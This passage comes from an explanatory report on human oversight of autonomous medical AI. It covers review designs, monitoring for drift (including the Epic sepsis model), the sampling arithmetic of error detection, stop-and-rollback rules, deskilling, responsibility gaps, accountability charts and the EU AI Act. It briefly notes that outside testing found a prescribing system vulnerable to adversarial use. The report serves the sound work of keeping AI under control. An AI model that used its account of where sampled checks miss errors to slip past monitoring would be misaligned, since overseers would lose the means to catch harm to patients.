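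For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care doctors took histories under the same restriction and passed their notes to a supervising doctor. Assessors who did not know whether the AI or a clinician had done the work rated the AI's histories and draft plans higher, and the final decisions after the doctor's review were better too. Review took less time than a full consultation had in earlier work. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no practice working under this restriction.

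The design has a doctor review the AI's work before it reaches the patient, but the doctor doesn't have to be free while the patient talks to the AI. It suits problems that can wait a few hours, so a patient with possible heart symptoms needs a faster route to care. Its weakness is that the doctor starts from a fluent, finished draft. Better final decisions may mostly reflect better drafts, and the study can't show how often the doctors would have caught a bad one. Google could have tested this by planting errors in the drafts. A health service that adopts this design should do so, and should let the doctor see the full conversation and question the patient directly.

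### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose that software explain its answers so reviewers can spot faulty reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different explanation formats on radiologists and other physicians. When the model set out its reasoning step by step, physicians were 12.2% more accurate than without the model and 7.2% more accurate than when it gave its answer with no explanation. A list of alternative diagnoses did less well than step-by-step reasoning.

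Other results are less favourable to explanations. Digital Health Insights describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and members of the public judged images of skin lesions, with an AI prediction alone or with an added explanation. Explanations did more harm than good in some situations, and confident-sounding text easily swayed the lay participants. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction. Different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same result, so a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping anyone tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

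Explanations seem to help when they give the reviewer something to check. A radiologist can take a few seconds to look at the area that the AI has marked on a mammogram. A nurse who reads "probably muscular, since the pain followed exertion" can look for exertion on the form, and phone the patient if it isn't there. A paragraph on why muscular pain is common at 61 would sound just as convincing but give the nurse nothing to look up. Sánchez suggests that easy checking may be why AI assistance has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested that directly. Explanations also do little about missing information, because software can't flag a symptom, such as breathlessness, that the patient never mentioned.

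### Checks that only move the blame

Some critics think much human review exists to protect the institution. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms and argues that requirements for human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

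Chiodo and colleagues classify reviewers by what they can change. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the software proceed or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the person makes a real choice at the end, such as picking one of several options. In an "involved interaction", the person and the software exchange information repeatedly, and the person's answers affect what the software does next. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interactions have the greatest potential for safety, though they make it harder to determine afterwards who was responsible for what.

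Many review screens offer only trivial monitoring. Suppose a nurse can only confirm or cancel a patient's appointment for a week from Thursday. If the nurse cancels, the patient has no appointment and somebody must start again, so the nurse has a strong reason to confirm. A third button that moves the patient to this afternoon would make the check a real decision with almost no extra work. Involved interaction, in which the nurse could ask the patient more questions and have the software rate her again, takes too long for 1,000 routine forms but would be feasible for the 100 doubtful ones.

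Human review can work, since the Swedish radiologists kept the final say over every scan and found more cancers. The critics' objection does hold for a reviewer who can't change the outcome, or who never does. A hospital can test its own review by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, and better information, more time and a third button don't help, the hospital should stop describing the system as supervised. It should then either hold the software to the standard of evidence for acting alone or switch it off.

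## Monitoring the algorithm and keeping the means to stop it

Software that was safe enough to act alone when it passed its tests may not remain so. The health service using it has to notice if its performance gets worse, stop it, and care for patients while it is off.

### What to watch after release

A GP practice whose software books appointments by itself could track five things.

| What to watch | Example | What a change could mean |
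|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of forms that mention breathlessness | A winter virus, or a reworded question |
| Outputs | Share of patients rated urgent | Sicker patients, or a changed threshold |
| Overrides | Bookings that the duty GP moves forward | The software is misjudging a complaint |
| Escalations | Forms that the software passes to a nurse | More unfamiliar cases, or too few being passed on |
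| Outcomes | Deaths and emergency admissions within 30 days | Missed illness |

The clinic can count the software's inputs and outputs on the same day, but these counts show only that something has changed. Outcomes show whether patients came to harm, but they become known late and are often recorded elsewhere. A patient whom the software wrongly clears of skin cancer may not notice the lesion growing until a year later. If the software made five serious errors a month, it would have made 60 by then. The patient may also see a different GP and have the lesion removed at a different hospital, so the clinic may never hear about the error.

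The practice should also break each figure down by patient group. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes comparing the share of urgent patients that triage software under-triages in each group, and setting a limit on the difference. A gap above the limit would trigger escalation or a return to an earlier version. This limit is hard to apply to small groups. Even if the software misses urgent patients at the same 10% rate in every group, it will miss two or more about a quarter of the time in a group with only 10 urgent patients, giving an observed rate of at least 20%. Practices would have to pool their figures or collect them for longer to tell unfairness from chance.

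### How an unchanged algorithm gets worse

Drift can affect an algorithm that nobody has modified, because the patients, forms or staff around it change. If a nearby walk-in clinic closes, for example, a GP practice will receive sicker patients than the ones its software was trained on.

The Covid-19 pandemic caused a sudden change of this kind. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that predicts sepsis. The share of inpatients for whom the model raised alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid patients to 21% three weeks after. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but nurses and doctors received 43% more alerts.

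The University of Michigan paused its algorithm's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported getting too many. The alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. The nurses could complain because they saw every alert. When software books appointments by itself, it may start to behave differently without any staff noticing.

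### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released that sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high, but it does not treat anyone.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The dispute was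 partly about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes for its definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that independent tests of this version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

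In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many false alarms. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the new version while more than 100 still used the original.

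Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. A hospital therefore has to choose one definition before release and keep to it, or it will mistake a change of definition for drift. Dutta and colleagues checked performance every week and detected no drift, but their study ran from March to August and did not cover a full winter.

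Once a model is in use, it can also distort the data that hospitals use to judge it. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help make the patient count as a case the model predicted, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treats is not counted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. Ideally they would have tested both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts too much to turn them off. Hospitals that depend this much on a model that only gives advice will find it even harder to switch off one that acts on its own.

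### How long a sample takes to find an error

Suppose that software makes 1,000 decisions a month and 0.5% of them, or five, are serious errors. Clinicians review a random 10% each month, as Utah plans to do in the later phases of its pilots. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one serious error is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%

On average, about 2.5 months pass before a sample contains an error. By then the software has made 12 or 13. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 30%, the average wait is about seven months and the software makes about 36 serious errors in that time.

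Reviewers can find errors sooner by concentrating on the decisions where errors are most likely. Suppose 200 of the decisions concern older patients or symptoms such as back pain, and these contain four of the five errors. If reviewers check 80 of those 200 and 20 of the rest, their chance of finding an error in a given month rises to 81% for the same amount of work. Checking the other 20 matters because the practice may be wrong about where the errors are.

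The practice can also link every decision to hospital and death records. Suppose 60% of serious errors lead to death or an emergency admission within 30 days, and 20 of the 1,000 patients die or are admitted for unrelated reasons. Reviewers would have only 23 cases to examine, three of which would be serious errors.

| Method | Cases reviewed a month | Chance that a month's decisions reveal an error | Errors found after three months, on average |
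|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 39% | 1.5 |
| Targeted sample | 100 | 81% | 4.9 |
| Linked outcomes, available a month late | 23 | 95% | 6 |

Linking outcomes finds more errors than targeted sampling with less work, though the month's delay means it finds the first error no sooner. It also gives reviewers information that the software never had. A reviewer who reads only the 61-year-old woman's form may agree that her back pain was routine, but will look again after learning that she had a heart attack. A 30-day link misses slow illnesses such as cancer, so the practice still needs samples and longer follow-up.

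Small practices can share the work of reviewing decisions. If 100 practices use the same software and each reviews a random 1% of its 1,000 monthly decisions, their joint sample will contain five serious errors in an average month and at least one in 99% of months.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A single error in a sample is a poor reason to switch software off. If the practice would accept a serious-error rate of 0.1%, software with that rate would have an error in its monthly sample of 100 about one month in ten. Waiting for two errors in the same sample would prevent nearly all these false alarms, but software with five times the acceptable rate would then run for 11 months on average before being switched off, and make about 56 serious errors.

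It is better to check the month's other 900 decisions as soon as the first error is found. They contain four or five more errors on average if the true error rate is 0.5%, or about one if it is 0.1%. At four minutes a form, the check takes 60 hours, so the practice needs to know in advance who will do it.

Some signals justify acting before anyone has counted errors. Liu and Liu distinguish withholding an action, downgrading the software's autonomy and suspending it. A practice's rules might look like this:

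| Signal | Who acts | How fast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software loses access to patient records | The system, automatically | At once | Withhold bookings and pass requests to a nurse |
| The share of patients rated urgent halves | Practice manager | Same day | Downgrade, so that a nurse confirms each booking |
| The monthly sample contains a serious error | Clinical safety officer | Within a day | Downgrade, and check the other 900 decisions |
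| The software books a patient with chest pain for next week | Any clinician | At once | Suspend all automatic bookings |

Any clinician should be able to suspend the software without asking permission, because a day's extra work after an unnecessary stop is less serious than the death a late stop may cause. Restarting it should require the safety officer's written approval. Being able to stop the software also protects against deliberate misuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside testing found Doctronic's prescribing system vulnerable to adversarial use.

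Switching the software off doesn't help patients it has already sorted. The woman with the aching back still has her slot a week from Thursday, and nobody will look at her form again unless the rule requires it. The practice therefore needs a record of each decision, including the patient's answers, the rating and the software version. Staff should begin with patients who are still waiting and whose symptoms resemble those in the known error, then work back to the date when the fault probably began. If that was two and a half months ago, there are 2,500 forms to recheck, or about four weeks' work for one nurse. With a prescribing agent, staff would also have to cancel uncollected prescriptions and take over any unfinished tasks.

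### Updating the software and going back

Updates can introduce new faults, and a company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes. Before switching, a practice can run the new version alongside the old one on live requests without using its output. If the two versions give the same answer to 970 of 1,000 requests, reviewers need to examine only the other 30 to see which version does better. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

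The practice should be able to return to the old version if the new one does worse. After the four US health systems switched to Epic's second model, they kept calculating the first model's scores in the background for research. This would also show whether the old version still worked, since it may have become less accurate while out of use. The old version also needs its own thresholds, instructions and connections to the record system. If it relied on a language model that the developer has since withdrawn, the practice cannot go back to it and must rely on its staff.

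### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Staff who take over also need to be good at the work. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

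The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the fall, and doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

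Another result suggests that AI was not the only cause. With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found unaided before it arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but deskilling alone wouldn't explain it. On the other hand, the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall.

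A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
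|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. These doctors were still learning during the trial, which could hide a loss of skill, and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, but that study has the same weakness.

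The doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help little in an emergency, because staff would be at their worst just after the software stopped. Neither study involved triage, and nurses who no longer sort any forms get less practice than doctors who still do every colonoscopy themselves. Xu and colleagues also raise the possibility of "mis-skilling", in which clinicians pick up the software's mistakes. A nurse who has seen hundreds of backaches rated routine may rate the next one the same way with the software off.

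### Keeping people who can take over

The group of practices that receives 600 forms a day and has one triage nurse left can't safely switch its algorithm off. Keeping all five nurses in case of a failure would remove most of the savings. It would be cheaper to decide beforehand which forms people will sort. Suppose a simple fixed rule, separate from the faulty algorithm, picks out the 200 forms a day that mention symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness. Two nurses could sort those in under seven hours. The other 400 patients would get a message saying their request will be delayed and how to get urgent help. Some of them would be ill, including the woman with the aching back if she forgot to mention her breathlessness. The group could therefore run this way for only a few days before bringing in more staff.

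Gaube and colleagues say that a person who intervenes must understand when to act and have the power to do so. Drills test both. Once a month, the group could switch the software off for a day without warning the nurses and record how long the change takes, how many forms are unread by evening and how many urgent patients staff find late. A full drill takes five nurses, so a group with two would need three temporary ones. Such a group could rehearse the reduced plan more often.

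Drills can also harm patients if the software is more accurate than the nurses. Suppose that 30 of the day's 600 patients are urgent, and that the software misses 10% of them and the nurses miss 20%. The nurses would then miss three more emergencies on a day without the software than the software would have missed. The group can reduce this risk by running the software silently and having someone check, during the day, every case where it disagrees with the nurses.

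Regular unaided practice is less demanding than full drills. Xu and colleagues propose protected exercises in which clinicians reason without AI, though nobody has yet shown that these preserve skills. In triage, the same exercises could also serve as monitoring. The nurses could rate a random 5% of forms before seeing the software's answer. That would be 30 forms a day, which takes two hours, and 600 forms over 20 working days. If 0.5% of decisions were serious errors, the sample would contain at least one in 95% of months.

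The cost of running the software includes keeping the nurses on staff, holding drill days and having staff practice without it. A group that leaves these costs out when deciding whether to buy will overestimate its savings, and will be tempted to cut them later because in most months nothing goes wrong.

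## Deciding who answers for the algorithm's decisions

When something goes wrong, the patient or family will ask who was responsible. If a GP misses a heart attack, they can ask the GP. If software offered the appointment based on the patient's form and no clinician read the form, the GP, the practice and the developer may each truthfully say that they did not make the decision. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for a harm because a machine made the decision. The moral question comes before the legal one, because a law can require someone to pay compensation even if nobody has shown that they did anything wrong.

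### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about machines that learn. It has four steps:

1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible if the machine does something else.
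3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for that case.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. The designers built the weapon to choose for itself, so its choices are not theirs. Blaming the officer who deployed it would sometimes mean blaming someone for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The machine cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic.

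One of Matthias's examples is a program that searches biopsy images for lung cancer cells. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A false cancer diagnosis harms a healthy person, but the programmers chose the less dangerous kind of error. Matthias argues that requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would not help, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

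The third step is the weakest for medicine, because many medical algorithms, such as DERM, do not learn while in use. DERM's developer may be unable to explain a particular result but can measure how often the results are wrong. Suppose a hospital's software checks 100 melanomas a year and has a 3% chance of missing each one. Nobody can predict which ones it will miss, but the chance that it will miss at least one that year is about 95%.

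Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. That is right about blame for a single missed melanoma. But a hospital that expects to miss three a year knows enough to give discharged patients a quick way back to a doctor, and we can fairly blame it if it doesn't.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use "responsibility" for several things, and that AI can weaken each. The examples here come from the hypothetical GP practice whose software told the 61-year-old woman to wait.

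| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom we can fairly blame | The GP, the practice and the developer each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | Her GP cannot tell her why the software rated her as routine |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to citizens | The health service cannot say how the software defines "urgent", because the company keeps that secret |
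| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | The developer's engineers think missed emergencies are the practice's concern |

All of these gaps can arise without machine learning. Large organisations produced them long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to a bad result. Stanford's vaccine formula used fixed rules that anyone could read, and managers still blamed the algorithm at first.

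A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A widow may receive compensation without anyone telling her what happened, and a company that can easily afford the payments has little reason to improve its software. Better explanations from the software might help the GP talk to patients, but they don't give anyone the authority to change a threshold. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think we can sometimes hold people responsible without such explanations. A manager who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system is answerable for that decision, however opaque the system is.

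### Whether the gap is real

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts responses to responsibility gaps into those that deny the gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that treat them as a serious problem. The sceptics point out that people choose to use these systems. Giubilini (2025) describes two of their arguments in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*. First, a doctor who relies on an opaque tool knows that it is opaque and should take that into account. Second, doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, for instance because of unconscious bias, yet we still hold them responsible.

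Giubilini thinks that whether a gap exists depends on what we expect of doctors. He separates blame from answerability, which means owing an explanation and perhaps an apology. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own is answerable to the family. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it is not, because people have no general obligation to guard against breaking vases. Doctors are obliged to protect their patients, so a doctor who relies on software that misses a skin cancer owes the patient an explanation, even if relying on it was reasonable.

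Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini cites, argue that a doctor can't justify relying on software just by showing that it is more accurate than the doctor, because the doctor must also show that relying on it was good enough. Patients may be entitled to a minimum standard of diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the software meets. If so, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided how much time and money to spend on diagnosis.

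Giubilini considers only cases in which a clinician makes the final decision. When an autonomous algorithm discharges a patient, no clinician has relied on its output. But the hospital meets both of Kiener's conditions, since it has a duty to protect its patients and put the software into service. Giubilini thinks the argument plausibly extends to whole health systems, though this needs more analysis. The argument extends more easily to answerability than to blame. A hospital can explain and apologise whether or not it was at fault, but blaming a hospital often means blaming nobody in particular, unless a named person approved the software.

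Other philosophers accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters much. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame in those cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions for AI are, and that engineers should not settle it alone. Their objection is weaker for a defibrillator, which has published accuracy goals, than for an agent that manages treatment for weeks.

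### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems to prevent the gaps, using an account of "meaningful human control" that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. The account sets two conditions, which apply to the software together with the people and rules around it.

The first condition, tracking, requires the whole arrangement of staff and software to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The software doesn't have to understand those reasons, because staff can supply what it lacks. GPs want to see breathless patients quickly, so if a patient reports breathlessness and her appointment stays a week away, tracking has failed. A practice can test tracking by changing one fact that ought to matter and checking whether the patient's appointment changes.

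The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, recognise their own responsibility for its behaviour, and be able to act on that responsibility. Suppose an engineer at the developer knows that the booking software underrates patients who describe breathlessness as tiredness, but considers safety the practice's responsibility. The lead GP feels responsible for every patient but does not know about the problem. Neither meets the condition, because the same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. An email from the engineer might be enough for the GP to meet it.

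An autonomous algorithm can satisfy both conditions, particularly if it does a narrow job in a predictable setting, because neither requires a person to approve each decision. It is harder to decide how much understanding is enough. A hospital could claim to satisfy the tracing condition because its safety officer once attended a one-hour briefing. It would learn more by asking the officer to say which patients the software works worst for and to show how to switch it off.

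### Blame for the nearest person

If nobody has assigned responsibility in advance, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because the blame they absorb protects the technology and the company behind it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator in the car, who could have intervened and did not. But Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the state share the blame and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

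Xu and colleagues describe a "responsibility paradox", in which a doctor remains accountable for decisions shaped by systems that the doctor did not design, cannot fully inspect and cannot govern alone. When an algorithm is autonomous, no doctor approves its decisions, but the hospital may still print a consultant's name on every discharge letter. If the software discharges 300 patients a week and the consultant has two hours a week to supervise it, each patient gets 24 seconds of supervision, so the consultant's name gives patients someone to blame but almost no protection.

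### What only the patient knows

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that patients also need some control over medical AI. Their example is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its developer has not fully disclosed how it works, but long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy reportedly raise a patient's score, which penalises people in rural areas. In one study, about 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for drugs had cancer.

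A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, because software had given her a high opioid risk score. The hospital gave her no chance to explain, and her record turned out to include her pet's medication. Doctors formally make the decision, but those who prescribe opioids despite a high score risk legal trouble and even losing their licence. Fear of blame can therefore push doctors to follow the software against their own judgement.

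Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers, for example by giving their word less weight than it deserves. It undermines tracking because the system cannot respond to facts that never reach it. Staff may treat the patient only as a source of data. Patients whom staff repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in their own accounts, and others stay silent because they expect nobody to take them seriously. A comment box on the form won't help much if patients have learned that nobody acts on comments.

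Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's argument is conceptual, and they deliberately chose a case in which the patient's account matters a great deal. They accept that it may matter less in reading scans. Skin lesions fall between the two, because a photograph shows how a mole looks today, but often only the patient can say how much it has grown.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, defends leaving some responsibility gaps open. He argues that some choices are tragic, because two duties conflict and whoever chooses must fail in one of them, as when a physician can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by choosing and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person moves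 the burden to that person, while handing it to a machine may reduce the burden, but only if we don't then look for a person to blame.

In the simulated pandemic that Van den Bosch and colleagues studied, participants did report this relief when the software triaged every patient. Danaher claims only that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, and notes that some systems make tragic choices harder.

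The argument fits the case of three patients who need one intensive care bed. It doesn't fit a missed cancer, where no duties conflict and the software has made a mistake. Even in the intensive care case, somebody chose the rule that the software applies. The burden moves from the doctor on duty at 3 a.m. to a committee that had months to consult people, which may well be an improvement. But a person should still explain the decision to the family of the patient who did not get the bed and answer their questions, which is possible without blaming the doctor.

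### A missed melanoma

In a hypothetical case, a GP refers a 52-year-old man to a hospital because of a mole on his calf. An assistant photographs the mole, and the software rates it benign and discharges him without a clinician looking at it. He had told the assistant the mole had bled twice, but the form had no place to record this. Fourteen months later, a surgeon removes a melanoma that has spread to his lymph nodes.

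In the developer's tests, the software missed 3% of melanomas overall but 4 of the 20 that had a crusted surface, which bleeding can cause. If the true miss rate for crusted melanomas were also 3%, the chance of four or more misses in 20 would be about 0.3%, so the developer had good reason to investigate. It reported the result in a technical appendix, but the hospital's managers read only the summary.

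| | What did they know? | What could they change? | What do they owe him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software often missed crusted melanomas | The algorithm, the form and the warnings to hospitals | An honest account of the error, and a correction |
| Hospital | The overall miss rate, and it could have asked for more | Which lesions the software may clear, and whether anyone checks them | An apology, an explanation, prompt treatment and a recheck of similar patients |
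| Supervising clinician | The number of discharges each week, but nothing about him | Whether the software keeps running, but not each decision | A truthful account of the clinician's role, and help in getting answers |
| Regulator | Whatever evidence the developer submitted | The conditions of approval | A public explanation of why it approved the software, and a review |

The developer deserves the most blame, because it knew about the weakness and could easily have added a question about bleeding. The hospital deserves some too, because it never asked which cancers the software missed and still let it discharge patients. The supervising clinician owes the man an explanation but has done nothing wrong, unless they had already seen similar misses and kept quiet. The regulator's share of the blame depends on whether it received the appendix.

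The assistant isn't in the table but is the person most likely to be blamed. An investigation could easily conclude that the assistant heard about the bleeding and failed to act. But the assistant had nowhere to record it and no power to stop the patient from being discharged.

Now suppose the mole looked ordinary, had never bled, and belonged to no group for which the software was known to do badly. The man is one of the three patients a year whom the hospital expected the software to miss. There may be nobody to blame, but the hospital still has to answer for accepting that number. It should be able to tell him how many melanomas its dermatologists would have missed and why it thought the arrangement was good for patients. If it never made that comparison, it is to blame for using the software without knowing whether patients would be safer, even though nobody could have predicted his case.

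### A responsibility chart

A hospital can settle most of these questions before it switches the software on. A chart for the skin clinic might look like this:

| Decision or task | Who answers for it | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many missed melanomas to accept | Medical director | Miss rates for the software and for dermatologists | Refuse or withdraw the software |
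| Which lesions the software may clear | Lead dermatologist | Miss rates by type of lesion and skin colour | Change the list without waiting for the developer |
| What the form asks | Developer's clinical lead | What patients tell staff that the form leaves out | Change the form |
| Acting on what the patient says | Clinic assistant | Which warning signs need a doctor | Stop a discharge on the spot |
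| Finding missed cancers | Clinical safety officer | Later diagnoses of discharged patients | Suspend the software |
| Answering a patient who comes to harm | Supervising consultant | The full record of the decision | Get answers from the developer by a deadline |
| Conditions of approval | Regulator | Full test results, including the weak spots | Restrict or withdraw approval |

The hospital can use the last two columns to check the tracing condition. If a person lacks the knowledge or power their row requires, the hospital should supply it or give the task to someone else. Each row of the actual chart should name one person, since two people may each assume the other is doing the job. Everyone named should agree in writing, and again whenever the software changes. The hospital can't assign duties to a regulator, but it can write down what it will report and when.

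Several rows depend on the developer's cooperation, which the hospital has to secure in the contract. Liu and Liu recommend terms that require the developer to give notice of important changes, investigate failures by a deadline, and share logs, version histories and results for different patient groups. The hospital should also have the right to pause or restrict the software and, where feasible, return to an earlier version. Its records should separate the settings it can change from those that only the developer controls. Liu and Liu say a hospital that cannot get the essential terms should restrict its use of the software or decline it. These are proposals, and a small clinic may have little bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others.

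The hospital can test the chart with a fictional complaint from a patient whose melanoma the software missed. The consultant should be able to find out within a few days what the software decided, who allowed it to decide alone and what will change. The chart is wrong if the consultant asks five departments and none of them knows.

Managers could also misuse the chart by assigning the riskiest decisions to junior staff. To prevent this, the person with the most power over a decision should answer for it. The assistant can answer for ignoring a warning sign on the list, but not for missing one that nobody listed. Even if everyone does their job, the software will miss some cancers, and the hospital will owe those patients an explanation and care. Whether it also owes them money depends on the law.

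## Meeting the law on oversight, liability and appeals

The law may require a developer or hospital to supervise its software, compensate patients the software harms, and let patients challenge its decisions. Some of the most important rules don't apply yet. Others require a person to be involved but don't require that person to be able to catch a mistake.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

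The AI Act (European Union, 2024), which regulates AI across all industries, puts extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. Software is also high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) estimates that this second group covers devices in roughly Class IIa and above, which leaves out simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

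The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. The dates in the table come from amendments that the EU passed in July 2026.

| Software | Why it is high-risk | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency patients without a clinical assessment | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises without diagnosing | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
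| Triage or diagnostic software that is a medical device needing outside assessment | Device rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Schedules medical appointments | Not covered by the triage rule | None under that rule |

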